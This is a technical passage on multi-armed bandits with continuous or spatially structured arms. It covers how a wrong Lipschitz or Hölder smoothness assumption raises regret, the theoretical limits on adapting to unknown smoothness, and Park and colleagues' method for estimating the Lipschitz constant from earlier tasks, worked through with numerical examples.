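The binning method for a continuum of arms uses the constant more cautiously. Suppose the arms fill the unit interval and the learner tunes the number of bins to L′ = L/ρ, so that ρ = 8 means a constant eight times too low. It then uses m = (L/ρ)^(2/3)·T^(1/3) bins. In the bound of Bubeck and colleagues, the first term, TL/m, still contains the true L, because the true slope determines how much the reward can vary within a bin. The second term, for the search among the bins, is of order √(Tm). Substituting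 m and dropping the constant factors gives

L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · (ρ^(2/3) + ρ^(−1/3)).

The bracketed term equals 2 when the constant is right. With ρ = 8 it is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, so the bound is 2.25 times as large. With ρ = 1/8 it is 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, so the bound is about 13% larger than with the right constant.

Dropping the constants makes this comparison understate the effect of using too many bins, because the search term in the full bound has a factor of 2√2.

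| Assumed constant L′ | Bound relative to the correct L, constants dropped | Bound relative to the correct L, constants kept |
|---|---|---|
| L/64 | 8.13 | 4.36 |
| L/8 | 2.25 | 1.41 |
| L | 1 | 1 |
| 8L | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| 64L | 2.03 | 2.97 |

If the constants are kept, guessing eight times too high is slightly worse than guessing eight times too low. For larger errors, guessing too low is again worse, because its penalty grows as the error to the power 2/3, while the penalty for guessing too high grows only as the error to the power 1/3.

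None of these errors causes linear regret. The learner uses the constant only to set the number of bins, never to reject a bin it hasn't tried. For any fixed ρ, the number of bins grows with T, so the average loss per round still shrinks towards zero. The drawback is that binning makes little use of smoothness even when L is correct, because samples from one bin provide no evidence about the next.

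Algorithms that use L to discard arms are more fragile. In each phase of Potfer and Perchet's elimination algorithm, the learner picks test points so that every remaining arm is within r/L′ of one of them, where r halves from phase to phase. It keeps the test points whose means might be within r of the best one's, along with the arms around them, and discards the rest. If L′ is at least the true constant, the test point nearest the best arm is at most r worse than that arm, so it survives. If the true constant is 4 and L′ is 1, that point can be up to 4r worse. The learner may then discard both the point and the best arm, and it can't recover the best arm because later phases search only the remaining region.

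How an algorithm divides its exploration among the arms also matters. CKL-UCB, the lighter algorithm of Magureanu and colleagues, explores by playing the least-sampled of the arms that could still beat the leader. In the six-arm problem with L′ = 0.1, it should spread its roughly 100 exploratory plays almost evenly over these arms. Arm 4 would get about 20 plays, and the chance that none of them would yield a reward is about 1%.

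A wrong Hölder exponent can change the growth rate of regret as well as its size. *X-Armed Bandits* (2010) analyses this for HOO, an algorithm that divides the space into a tree of ever smaller cells and uses the assumed smoothness to bound the best expected reward in each cell. Suppose that, in one dimension, the expected reward falls away from its peak in proportion to the square of the distance, so the correct exponent is 2. With that exponent, regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. If the user cautiously assumes an exponent of 1, it grows roughly like T^0.6. Over a million rounds, that is about 4,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the user assumes too high an exponent, or the right exponent with too small a constant, the paper offers no guarantee, and HOO may stay at a local peak for a very long time, "possibly indefinitely".

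Jerge and Jana (2026), in *Canopy*, measured the effect of a wrong constant on a similar tree search. Half of their simulated tree was smooth and the other half rough, so no single constant suited both. The best fixed value, 0.8, gave a final regret of 3,127. A value of 3.0 raised the regret to 3,424 because the learner explored too much everywhere, and a value of 0.05 raised it to 4,076 because the learner explored the rough half too little and missed the optimum. These errors weren't equal in size, since the low value was 16 times too small and the high one less than four times too large. A version that estimated the smoothness of each part of the tree during the task had a slightly lower regret than the best fixed value, 3,029. Unlike the learner in the six-arm problem, it could easily sample random points anywhere below a branch to measure how much rewards varied there before deciding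 whether to search further.

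## Why not estimate the smoothness within the new task?

A learner could ignore earlier tasks and measure the smoothness of the new task before relying on it. This takes some rounds, but a learner with a million rounds can spare them. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the learner knows about the reward function.

### Explore first, then choose the bins

Bubeck and colleagues proposed a two-phase method for a continuum of arms. In one dimension, the learner first divides the unit interval into m equal bins and plays E random points in each. It roughly estimates the slope between neighbouring bins by dividing the difference between their average rewards by the distance between them, 1/m. It then takes the steepest slope and adds m·√((2/E)·log(2mT)) to allow for noise. In the second phase, it uses the result in place of L to choose a new number of bins, and then runs the ordinary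 binning method.

Averaging over a bin can hide a steep slope, because a reward that rises and falls inside one bin barely changes the bin's average. Bubeck and colleagues therefore assume that the second derivative of the reward function never exceeds M, so the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. The steepest slope between the true bin averages then lies between L − 7M/m and L, so it is at least L/8 when m is at least 8M/L.

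For a million rounds, one of the suggested settings gives 17 bins with 867 plays each, or about 14,700 rounds of exploration. The allowance for noise is then 3.4, so if the true constant L is 1, the estimate can be as high as 7.8. This crude estimate is good enough for binning, because the regret bound rises by only about half when the assumed constant is eight times too high.

The learner doesn't need to know L or M, and its regret has the same order as the oracle's in both L and T once T is large enough. With the setting above, the guarantee takes effect after about (1 + 8M/L)^4.87 rounds. That is 44,000 rounds if M = L, and about two billion if M = 10L, which allows the slope to go from zero to its maximum within a tenth of the interval. Other settings make the remaining error terms shrink faster but can raise the exponent from 4.87 to 60.

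Bubeck and colleagues thought the need for a bound on the second derivative might be an artifact of their analysis, but later work showed that some such restriction is necessary.

### Low regret on smooth functions has a price

In *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) proved that no algorithm can match the oracle's worst-case regret at every degree of smoothness at once. Hadiji restated their theorem to also cover the constant L. He requires the Hölder condition only around a best arm x*, meaning that the mean reward at any x is at most L·|x* − x|^α below the maximum. This weaker requirement allows the exponent α to exceed 1.

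Take a smoother class of functions and a rougher one that contains it, with exponent α and constant L. If an algorithm's regret is at most B on every function in the smoother class, then its worst-case regret on the rougher class is at least

2^(−10) · T · L^(1/(α+1)) · B^(−α/(α+1)),

provided that L is not extremely small or large for the given T and B. Since B has a negative exponent, the better the algorithm does on smooth functions, the worse it must do on some rough one.

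The proof starts from a smooth function that is flat except for a gentle peak of height Δ/2 in the right half of the interval. It then divides the left half into K cells and, for each cell, constructs a rougher function by adding a steep peak of height Δ in that cell.

On the smooth function, every play in the left half loses at least Δ/2, so a learner whose regret is at most B makes at most 2B/Δ such plays. At least one of the K cells gets at most 2B/(ΔK) of them. Detecting a peak of height Δ takes about 1/Δ² plays, so if ΔB/K is small, the learner can't distinguish the smooth function from the one with a steep peak in that cell. On the function with the peak, it will spend many of its rounds elsewhere, losing at least Δ/2 each time, so its regret is of order TΔ.

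A peak of height Δ needs a width of about (Δ/L)^(1/α), so K can be at most of order (L/Δ)^(1/α). Since ΔB/K must also be small, Δ can be as large as order L^(1/(α+1))·B^(−α/(α+1)), and multiplying by T gives the theorem. The flat and real versions of the six-arm problem in the previous section pose the same difficulty.

Suppose an algorithm is optimal for exponent 1, with regret of order T^(2/3). At exponent 1/2, its regret is then at least of order T·(T^(2/3))^(−1/3) = T^(7/9), whereas an algorithm given the exponent achieves order T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, these orders are about 46,000 and 32,000. Their ratio, T^(1/36), grows without limit but very slowly.

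The constant L can be the unknown instead. Let both classes have exponent 1, with T = 10^6 and B = 10^4, which is the optimal order when L = 1. On functions with L = 64, the regret is then at least of order 10^6 × 8/100 = 80,000. With L known it would be of order 4 × 10^4 = 40,000. The learner could get down to 40,000 on these functions only by accepting a B of 40,000 on the smooth ones too, in which case it might as well assume L = 64 from the start. (These are orders of growth. With the proven factor of 2^(−10), the theorem itself guarantees a regret of only 78 here.)

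This second example is compatible with the positive result of Bubeck and colleagues. A peak with slope L and height Δ must turn from rising to falling within a width of about 2Δ/L, so its second derivative must reach at least about L²/Δ. As T grows, the peaks in the proof become lower and narrower, and their second derivatives eventually exceed any fixed bound M.

Not knowing the smoothness can increase regret more when the reward functions are otherwise easy. *On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning* (Locatelli, 2021) considers functions for which the arms within ε of the best one occupy a share of the interval at most proportional to ε. The optimal regret is then of order √T at smoothness exponent 1 and T^(2/3) at exponent 1/2. But an algorithm that achieves √T at exponent 1 must have regret of at least order T^(3/4) at exponent 1/2. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is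 a regret of about 32,000 instead of 10,000.

The limits of estimation within a task are even clearer for instance-dependent regret with finitely many arms. Every instance satisfies the Lipschitz condition for a large enough L, so a learner without information about L can be uniformly good for all values of L only if it is uniformly good on every instance. The lower bound of Magureanu and colleagues that applies to it is therefore the one without structure. In task B, its regret for large T is at least 4.36·log T, so it cannot match the 3.67·log T of a learner given L = 1.5, however accurately it estimates L along the way. If it were given an upper limit of 3 on L beforehand, the coefficient would be 4.10. Such a limit has to come from outside the task, and earlier tasks are one possible source.

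### Choosing where to do well

Since no algorithm is best for every degree of smoothness, Hadiji asked which compromises are possible. He describes an algorithm by its rate function θ, where T^θ(α) is the order of its worst-case regret at exponent α, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rate function is admissible if some algorithm achieves it and no algorithm does at least as well at every α and better at one. He proved that the admissible rate functions are exactly

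θ_m(α) = max(m, 1 − m·α/(α+1)), for m between 1/2 and 1.

The number m is the exponent of T that the learner accepts on the smoothest functions. The table compares the rates for four choices of m with the rate of a learner that knows α.

| Hölder exponent α | α known | m = 1/2 | m = 3/5 | m = 2/3 | m = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
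| 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

For any choice of m, there is exactly one value of α at which the learner does as well as one that knows α, and it does worse at all others. Hadiji calls tuning m "an unavoidable choice for the player to make". The learner can't use the new task to make this choice in advance, but it could use experience with similar tasks. If α was close to 1 in all of them, m = 2/3 is the natural setting, and the learner still has a guarantee if the new task is rougher.

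Hadiji's algorithm MeDZO (Memorize, Discretize, Zoom Out) attains all of these rates. Its input is B, the regret that the learner accepts on smooth functions, usually set to T^m. Most algorithms for smooth bandits start with wide bins and refine them, but MeDZO starts with narrow bins and widens them. With T = 10^6 and B = 1,000, it plays 2,048 bins for 2,048 rounds, then 1,024 bins for 4,096 rounds, and keeps halving the number of bins and doubling the number of rounds until the ninth and last stage, which has 8 bins.

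At each stage the learner restarts its bandit algorithm and adds one extra arm for every earlier stage. When it chooses one of these arms, it repeats an action drawn at random from those it played in that stage. The arm's mean reward is therefore the average of those actions' mean rewards, so the learner can always do about as well per round as it did in any earlier stage.

Searching among the bins adds about the same regret at every stage, because that regret depends on the number of bins times the number of rounds, which stays constant. On a smooth function, a few wide bins are enough, and the total regret stays near B. On a rough function, the bins eventually become too wide to isolate the peak. From then on, the learner can rely on the extra arms, which preserve the average loss of the last stage whose bins were narrow enough. That loss matches the Δ in the impossibility proof up to logarithmic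 factors, and so the upper and lower bounds match to the same degree.

The proven bound is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. For B = 1,000 it includes a factor of about 13,000, so over a million rounds the bound exceeds a million. Hadiji also ran simulations on three reward functions, with 300,000 rounds and 75 repetitions. MeDZO had reasonable regret without tuning, while the regret of two algorithms that require α depended on the value supplied. One of them, a simple binning method, did surprisingly well when given an α that overstated the function's smoothness, which fits binning's tolerance for wrong assumptions.

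Locatelli points out that a learner with only two candidate exponents has a simpler option. It can explore under the rougher assumption for a limited number of rounds, then apply the smoother assumption to the arms still in contention. The length of the first phase determines the compromise, which is again the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

### Decisions that depend on context

In contextual bandit problems, such as the Netflix example, smoothness describes how each arm's mean reward changes with the context, the information the learner sees before choosing an arm. Gur and colleagues proved that adaptation is impossible here too, at least for some pairs of exponents.

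Suppose the context is a single number and the probability of a context where the two arms' means differ by less than δ is at most proportional to δ. The optimal regret at exponent 1 is then of order T^(1/3), or 100 over a million rounds. Gur and colleagues' bound implies that an algorithm that is optimal at exponent 2 has regret of at least order T^(2/5) at exponent 1, or about 250.

Ma and Cai (2025), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards*, found a much larger increase in regret for the same two exponents. They study contexts with many features, where each arm's mean reward depends only on one weighted sum of the features, and the learner knows neither the weights nor how the reward depends on the sum. If an algorithm is optimal at exponent 2, its regret at exponent 1 exceeds the optimum by a factor of at least order T^(4/15). Its regret is then at least of order T^(3/5),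 which is about 4,000 when T is one million. Their proof also works when the reward depends on only one feature, so the difficulty of adapting does not come from the dimension of the context.

### Rewards that are equally rough at every scale

The impossibility proofs rely on functions that look smooth almost everywhere but are rough in a small region. Gur and colleagues exclude such functions with a condition called self-similarity, which sets a minimum roughness at every scale below some fixed one, whereas a Hölder condition sets a maximum. More precisely, if we divide the contexts into cells of width h and fit a polynomial in each, the error must be at least b·h^α somewhere, for a fixed b > 0. For α up to 1, the polynomial can be a constant.

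The function √x near x = 0, where its exponent is 1/2, shows how this reveals the smoothness. Its value at 0 is 0, but its average is 0.067 over the interval from 0 to 0.01 and 0.0067 over the interval from 0 to 0.0001. The second interval is 100 times narrower, but the discrepancy between the average and the value at 0 is only 10 times smaller, so the exponent is log 10/log 100 = 1/2. For the function x, the discrepancy would also be 100 times smaller, which gives an exponent of 1. Under self-similarity, a learner can measure the discrepancy at coarse scales, where it is large enough to detect, and infer how the function behaves at finer ones.

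Gur and colleagues use this in a policy called SACB (Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits). In each cell, the learner alternates between the two arms and estimates their mean rewards twice, once averaging over a wide window and once over a narrow one. It collects larger and larger samples until the two estimates differ by more than noise could cause. A smaller discrepancy takes a larger sample to detect, so the sample size at which this happens indicates the exponent. To be safe, the policy deliberately estimates the exponent slightly too low, then passes it to a standard algorithm for known smoothness. Its regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

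Self-similarity does not make the problem easier for a learner that already knows the smoothness exponent. Gur and colleagues showed that the lower bounds for known smoothness keep the same order when all the reward functions are self-similar. The condition removes only the functions whose smoothness a learner would misjudge.

However, the proven bound on the error in the estimated exponent shrinks very slowly, like log log T/log T with a large constant in front. With one-dimensional contexts and an exponent known to be between 0.5 and 1, the bound is about 10 at a million rounds, so it is not useful for a task of that length.

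Ma and Cai proved a similar result for their problem, also under self-similarity. Their learner needs a range for the exponent in advance, and the theorem does not apply to every range because the initial exploration has to be short enough not to dominate the regret. If the lower end is 0.9, the upper end has to be above 4, which excludes the range from 0.9 to 1.9 that they used in their simulations.

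Earlier tasks could supply a plausible range of exponents and show whether past reward functions were self-similar. They can't guarantee that the new task's reward function will be self-similar too, because the old data can't reveal a rough spot in it.

### A known maximum

A learner can also adapt if it is given the best mean reward, but not which arm has it. In the impossibility proof, the smooth function has a lower maximum than the rough ones. A learner given the maximum of a rough function would detect that the gentle peak fell short by Δ/2 and would keep searching.

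The same knowledge would have kept the learner that assumed L′ = 0.75 in task B from settling on arm 5, which has a mean of 0.60. Given the best mean of 0.80, the learner would have detected that it was losing 0.20 per round.

Locatelli turns this idea into an algorithm that runs many copies of a simple search method, each with a different assumed exponent. Because the learner knows the maximum, it can estimate how much regret each copy has accumulated. The algorithm gives the next √T rounds to the copy with the least estimated regret. This keeps the copies' regrets roughly equal, so the total is at most about the number of copies times the regret of the best one. The number of copies grows only like (log T)³, so the total regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, though, the method needs about 2,200 copies, and giving each even one block of 1,000 rounds would take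 2.2 million.

Knowing how much regret the best copy should have is also enough, even without knowing the maximum. The learner then drops any copy whose total reward falls too far behind the leader's. This works for functions with a single sharp peak, for which the optimal regret is about √T regardless of the exponent.

Earlier tasks could reveal a maximum reward. The best mean is 0.80 in both task A and task B, although it belongs to different arms. If many tasks had shared this maximum, the learner could carry over 0.80 as a structural parameter in its own right. This would be risky in the wireless problem, where a poor channel can lower the throughput of every rate. If the learner assumed a maximum of 0.80 in a task whose best arm had a mean of 0.60, it would keep searching for an arm that doesn't exist.

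### When exploration is free

Adaptation is much easier if the learner only has to recommend an arm at the end. Bad rewards along the way don't count towards its simple regret, which is the gap between the best mean and the mean of the recommended arm. Hadiji describes a method that comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible simple regret without knowing L or α. With a million rounds, the learner tries 20 different numbers of bins (2, 4, 8 and so on) for 25,000 rounds each. Each trial yields one candidate arm. The learner then plays each candidate 25,000 times and recommends the one with the highest average reward.

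Most of these trials use an unsuitable number of bins. That is harmless here because a bad candidate will lose the final comparison. But a learner that has to earn rewards throughout earns less in every such trial.

A learner could explore in this way for n rounds and then play the recommended arm for the rest of the task. At exponent 1, exploration can add regret of order n, and the recommended arm loses about n^(−1/3) in each later round. The best choice is n = T^(3/4), which gives a total regret of order T^(3/4), or 32,000 over a million rounds. The optimum when the smoothness is known is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000.

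The learner has already collected the data from earlier tasks, so using them to estimate smoothness requires no extra samples from the new task.

### Samples limit L only from below

Even free samples set only a lower limit on L unless they cover every arm. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* gives a method for calculating this limit. For each candidate constant λ, the method checks whether any function with that Lipschitz constant fits the sample means closely enough to be plausible given the noise. The smallest λ that passes is a lower confidence bound on L. With a 95% confidence level, it exceeds L in at most 5% of cases.

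For normally distributed rewards and points drawn at random, the paper proves that this bound converges to the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. It therefore suggests using the bound as an estimate of L, and lowering the confidence level to make overestimates more likely, since an overestimate is the safer error. But a confidence level of, say, 50% only allows overestimates in up to half of all cases, without ensuring that any occur. To get a true upper limit from incomplete samples, the learner needs a further assumption. Bubeck and colleagues, for example, used the bound M on the second derivative to limit how much steepness their bins could miss.

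With finitely many arms, the learner can get an upper limit on L by sampling all of them thoroughly. Estimating every mean in task B to within 0.05 would place L between 1.17 and 1.83. This takes about 400 plays per arm, and 400 plays of each of the four suboptimal arms add 400 × 1.80 = 720 to the regret. According to the linear program, a learner that ignored smoothness would have a regret of only about 60 over a million rounds, and knowing L would reduce it by about 10. Measuring L this precisely is therefore not worthwhile for a single task. At a reduction of 10 per task, it would take more than 70 later tasks to offset the added regret, although the reduction can be far larger in problems with many closely spaced arms.

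## How can the Lipschitz constant be estimated from earlier tasks?

When measuring the Lipschitz constant L within a new task is impractical, a learner can estimate it from the samples it collected in M earlier tasks. Park and colleagues developed such an estimator, with a proven guarantee, for a finite set of arms at known positions.

### The estimator

The method has four steps.

1. In each earlier task m, the learner computes the average reward θ̂_m(i) of every arm i.
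2. It finds L̂_m, the steepest slope between any two of these averages.
3. It sorts the M slopes and takes the ⌈βM⌉-th largest. The user chooses β, a share between 0 and 1, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. It adds a margin ε_β to that slope and calls the result L̂_β.

In task M + 1, the learner runs π(L̂_β), the structure-tracking algorithm described earlier, with L̂_β in place of L. This estimate stays fixed for the whole task, so an unlucky start can't lower it the way it lowered the running estimate in the six-arm problem.

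Here is an invented history of ten tasks whose closest arms are 0.1 apart.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True steepest slope L_m | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Estimated slope L̂_m | 2.2 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The true L is 5.0, the largest value in the upper row. With β = 0.2, the learner takes the second-largest estimate, 5.1, and adds a margin of 2 to get 7.1. It skips the highest estimates in case noise has exaggerated them, and adds the margin because a final value below L can cause linear regret.

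### Why not take the largest slope?

Since L is the largest of the true slopes, a natural estimate is the largest estimated slope, L̂_m. Noise raises L̂_m more often than it lowers it, because the largest estimated slope tends to come from a pair of arms whose difference was overestimated. Even when all arms in a task have the same mean, L̂_m will almost always be positive.

Using the largest estimated slope overestimates the Lipschitz constant more as the number of tasks grows. Suppose two arms 0.1 apart have means of 0.4 and 0.6 in every task, so the true slope is 2, and the learner plays each arm 100 times per task. The estimated slope then has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The largest of 10 such estimates is about 3.1 on average, the largest of 100 is about 3.8, and the largest of 1,000 is about 4.3. In principle, it can reach 10 if one arm gives a reward of 1 on every play in a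 task and the other gives 0.

By contrast, the 80th percentile of the slope estimates settles near 2.6. More tasks make this figure steadier, but only more plays per arm within each task can bring it closer to 2.

In their 2021 conference version, Park and colleagues point out that taking the largest slope amounts to setting β = 1/M. Their theorem then requires M to exceed a multiple of M log M, which is impossible once M is large, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

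### What the earlier tasks have to be like

The guarantee requires two conditions. The first, called the learnability condition, is that at least a share α of the earlier tasks are nearly as steep as the steepest one, with L_m ≥ L − ε_α. In the ten-task history, four tasks have slopes of at least 4, so this condition holds with α = 0.4 and ε_α = 1. The second is that the user sets β below α and ε_β above ε_α. Otherwise, the ⌈βM⌉-th largest slope might come from a task whose slope is far below L.

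The minimal-exploration condition requires the learner to have played every arm at least τ times in every earlier task. This includes bad arms, because the steepest slope may lie between two of them.

### Why the estimate is unlikely to be far off

Let Δx be the smallest distance between two arms, and let ε′ = ε_β − ε_α. Park and colleagues start with Hoeffding's inequality for independent rewards between 0 and 1. It implies that after τ plays of an arm, the probability that the arm's average reward differs from its expected reward by u or more is at most 2·exp(−2u²τ).

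If every average in a task is within ε′Δx/2 of the true mean, the difference between any two arms is off by at most ε′Δx. No two arms are closer than Δx, so every slope is off by at most ε′. With K arms, this gives

P(|L̂_m − L_m| ≥ ε′) ≤ 2K·exp(−ε′²Δx²τ/2).

No true slope exceeds L, so the ⌈βM⌉-th largest estimate can exceed L + ε′ only if the learner overestimates the slope by more than ε′ in at least βM tasks.

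The final estimate falls below L only if the ⌈βM⌉-th largest estimated slope is below L − ε_β. In that case, fewer than ⌈βM⌉ tasks have estimated slopes of L − ε_β or more. At least αM tasks have true slopes of L − ε_α or more, so the learner must have underestimated at least (α − β)M of them by more than ε′.

The noise in different tasks is independent, so the probability that a particular group of tasks all go wrong is the product of their separate probabilities. There are at most 2^M possible groups. Allowing for all of them, Park and colleagues find that L̂_β lies outside the range from L to L + 2ε_β − ε_α with probability at most

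2·exp(−(Δx²ε′²/4)·min{β, α − β}·τM),

provided that

τ ≥ (4/(Δx²ε′²))·(log(2K) + 1/min{β, α − β}).

The condition on τ makes each task reliable enough to outweigh the number of possible groups.

Using Hoeffding's inequality here leaves a gap, because it assumes that the number of plays is fixed in advance, while a bandit algorithm decides how often to play an arm based on the rewards it has seen. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) notes that the resulting averages are biased, and *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) describes the bias as systematically downward. An arm that does badly at first keeps its low average because the learner stops playing it, whereas further plays correct an average that started too high.

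Because the minimal-exploration condition guarantees every arm at least τ plays, the learner can fix this problem by averaging only the first τ rewards from each arm. The number of rewards averaged then doesn't depend on their values, so the inequality applies.

### The guarantee, with numbers

An estimate that is too low could cost the learner up to 1 per round, or T in total. Park and colleagues therefore ask for enough data to bring the probability of a bad estimate down to 2/T, so that bad estimates add at most 2 to the expected regret. This requires

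τM ≥ 4·log T / (Δx²ε′²·min{β, α − β}).

If both requirements hold and the new task obeys the bound L, the regret of π(L̂_β) for large T is at most

(1 + λ)·C(θ, L + 2ε_β − ε_α)·log T,

where λ > 0 is again as small as the user likes. The learner does about as well as an oracle whose Lipschitz constant is slightly too high. Park and colleagues also show that C(θ, L′) approaches C(θ, L) as L′ falls towards L, provided that the best arm and the solution of the linear program are unique. With enough past data, the learner can therefore come close to the true oracle.

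Consider 20 arms placed on a square, with the closest pair 0.1 apart, and tasks of 100,000 rounds. Let α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and ε′ = 1. The minimum number of plays is

τ = (4/0.01) × (log 40 + 1/0.2) = 400 × 8.69 ≈ 3,500 per arm in each task.

The second requirement is τM ≥ 4 × 11.5/(0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 23,000. Dividing by 3,500 gives 6.6, so seven tasks are enough. The 2021 version of the theorem had a stricter requirement on M, which gives 34 tasks for the same settings.

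Seven tasks are not many, but playing each of 20 arms 3,500 times takes about 70,000 rounds, or 70% of every task. This requirement is somewhat loose. If we count the possible groups of tasks exactly and apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to differences between arms, about 1,300 plays of each arm are enough for seven tasks, which is still about a quarter of each task.

When the learner explores this thoroughly, the largest slope is a reasonable choice. The probability that it exceeds L by more than ε′ is at most M times the bound for a single task. Keeping that probability below 1/T takes about 3,400 plays per arm with seven tasks and 4,400 with 1,000 tasks, because the number of plays needed grows only with the logarithm of M. The theorem fails at β = 1/M partly because its allowance of 2^M groups is generous. The largest slope is a poor choice mainly when there are many tasks with few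 plays in each.

The precision in this example is also low. If ε_α = 1 and ε_β = 2, the guarantee allows an estimate of up to L + 3, which is 4.5 for task B, where L = 1.5. The coefficient of log T would then be 4.29, compared with 3.67 for the correct constant and 4.36 for no structure, so the learner would lose nearly all of the reduction that the correct constant gives. Because the required number of plays grows as 1/ε′², an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many plays.

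### How little data could any estimator use?

Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They consider estimators that stay between L and L + ε except with a probability that shrinks like a power of 1/T, and show that every such estimator needs

Δx²·(ε − ε_α)²·α·τM ≥ a constant × log T.

The proof compares two histories that are hard to tell apart. In both, all arms have the same mean except one, which has a higher mean and is Δx away from its nearest neighbour. In history A, the gap between the best arm's mean and the others' is L·Δx in every task, so every task has a slope of L. History B is the same except that the gap is larger by (ε − ε_α)·Δx in a fraction α of the tasks.

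History B satisfies the learnability condition for a constant of L + ε, so the estimate there must be at least L + ε. In history A, it must be at most L + ε. The estimator must therefore distinguish the two histories, and only samples of the leading arm in the altered tasks can help. If the learner played that arm τ times per task, it has about ατM such samples. Each provides evidence of order (ε − ε_α)²Δx², and the total must be at least of order log T.

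If β is a fixed fraction of α, the estimator's requirement on τM matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so no other method can reduce it by more than that. The lower bound does not imply that the separate minimum on τ is necessary, so a different estimator might work with a great many tasks in which the learner played each arm only a few times.

### Choosing β and the margin

Park and colleagues recommend a β of about α/2 because the requirements depend on min{β, α − β}, which is largest at β = α/2. They also suggest setting ε_β to about 2ε_α. If ε_β is barely above ε_α, ε′ is close to zero and the requirements become very large, while a much larger ε_β raises the estimate needlessly. When ε_β = 2ε_α, ε′ equals ε_α and the estimate is at most L + 3ε_α.

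This advice assumes suitable values of α and ε_α, but the same history satisfies the learnability condition for many pairs. The table below compares four pairs that fit the ten-task history, again with 20 arms and 100,000 rounds per task.

| α | ε_α | Highest estimate the guarantee allows (L = 5) | Plays needed per arm in each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 25,900 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 3,500 |
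| 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 2,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 700 |

A task of 100,000 rounds allows only 5,000 plays of each arm, too few for the most precise setting. The setting that needs the fewest plays is useless, because an assumed constant of 11 would exclude nothing when no slope in this problem can exceed 10. The two settings in between are feasible, but their estimates can be too high by 60% or more.

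The learner doesn't know the true slopes, so it can't read off valid pairs as we did here. Park and colleagues address this by assuming a shape for the distribution of slopes near L. In the simplest case, they assume that for every z up to L, at least a fraction (z/L)^γ of the earlier tasks have slopes within z of L. If the slopes are evenly spread between 0 and L, γ is 1. A larger γ means that fewer tasks need to have slopes near L. At γ = 2, the condition requires only 1% of tasks to have slopes within L/10 of L.

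Under this assumption, the number of tasks needed grows at least like (L/ε_β)^γ. With a margin ε_β of L/10, that factor is 10 for γ = 1, 100 for γ = 2 and 1,000 for γ = 3. Earlier tasks therefore help little if steep ones are rare.

Park and colleagues also give a heuristic that tunes β and the margin after every task. It works as follows.

- The margin is a fixed fraction c of the largest estimated slope so far, for example a tenth.
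- A provisional value of L is the largest estimated slope times a factor q ≥ 1. To find q, the algorithm leaves out each fifth of the tasks in turn, divides the overall maximum by the maximum of the remaining tasks, and averages the five ratios.
- It fits γ by least squares to the shares of tasks whose slopes lie within each distance of the provisional L.
- If γ is at most 1, it sets β to the margin divided by the provisional L, raised to the power γ. If γ is greater than 1, it uses the average β from earlier tasks.

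If tasks 2 and 4 are in different fifths of the ten-task history, the maximum changes only when the algorithm leaves out the fifth containing task 4. The five ratios are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6.3/5.1, so q is about 1.05. With c = 0.1, β is (0.1/1.05)^γ, which is about 0.1 for γ = 1 and 0.3 for γ = 1/2.

The proof for this setting does not cover the heuristic, because it requires β to be at most about 0.068 times the value the heuristic uses. A high γ often means that one estimated slope is far above the rest, and the rule for γ > 1 treats that slope as an outlier caused by noise. If a task really were that steep, the estimates would look the same, and the learner would risk underestimating L.

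### Who pays for the exploration?

The learner in the numerical example has to use 70% of each earlier task for exploration that a learner interested only in that task would avoid. An efficient algorithm that ignores structure plays an arm like arm 1 of task B about 1.20·log T times, or 14 times in 100,000 rounds. This number grows with T, which is why Park and colleagues remark that long tasks satisfy the condition on τ naturally, but 3,500 plays of such an arm would take about e^2900 rounds.

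This conflict is general. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, study experiments such as clinical trials, where the experimenter wants both good outcomes for participants and precise estimates of differences between treatments. They show that minimising regret makes those estimates less precise, because some treatments get few observations. They look for designs that can't be improved on one aim without doing worse on the other.

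Suppose 19 of the 20 arms are worse than the best one by 0.2. Playing each of them 3,500 times adds about 13,000 to the regret of a task. According to the linear program, a learner that ignored smoothness and did not explore to help later tasks would have a regret of at most about 550 per task. Over seven tasks, the extra regret is about 89,000. Even if knowing L removed all regret from later tasks, it would take more than 160 of them to make up for this.

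Less extra exploration is needed when the gaps between arms are small. If the means are near 1/2, an ordinary learner needs about log T/(2Δ²) plays to rule out an arm that is worse by Δ. For a gap of 0.04, that is roughly 3,600 plays, so the learner would meet the condition without any extra exploration. The data may also come from a source where regret doesn't matter, such as a simulator or an old randomised experiment.

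Often, though, the earlier tasks involve different people from the later ones. Raghavan (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describes exploration as an externality that future users impose on the current user. Later users can benefit greatly. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that a "free rider", a learner that watches others explore, can keep its regret below a constant however long it plays, for instance if another learner uses an upper-confidence-bound algorithm. Knowing L helps a later learner less than this, since it only shortens the search.

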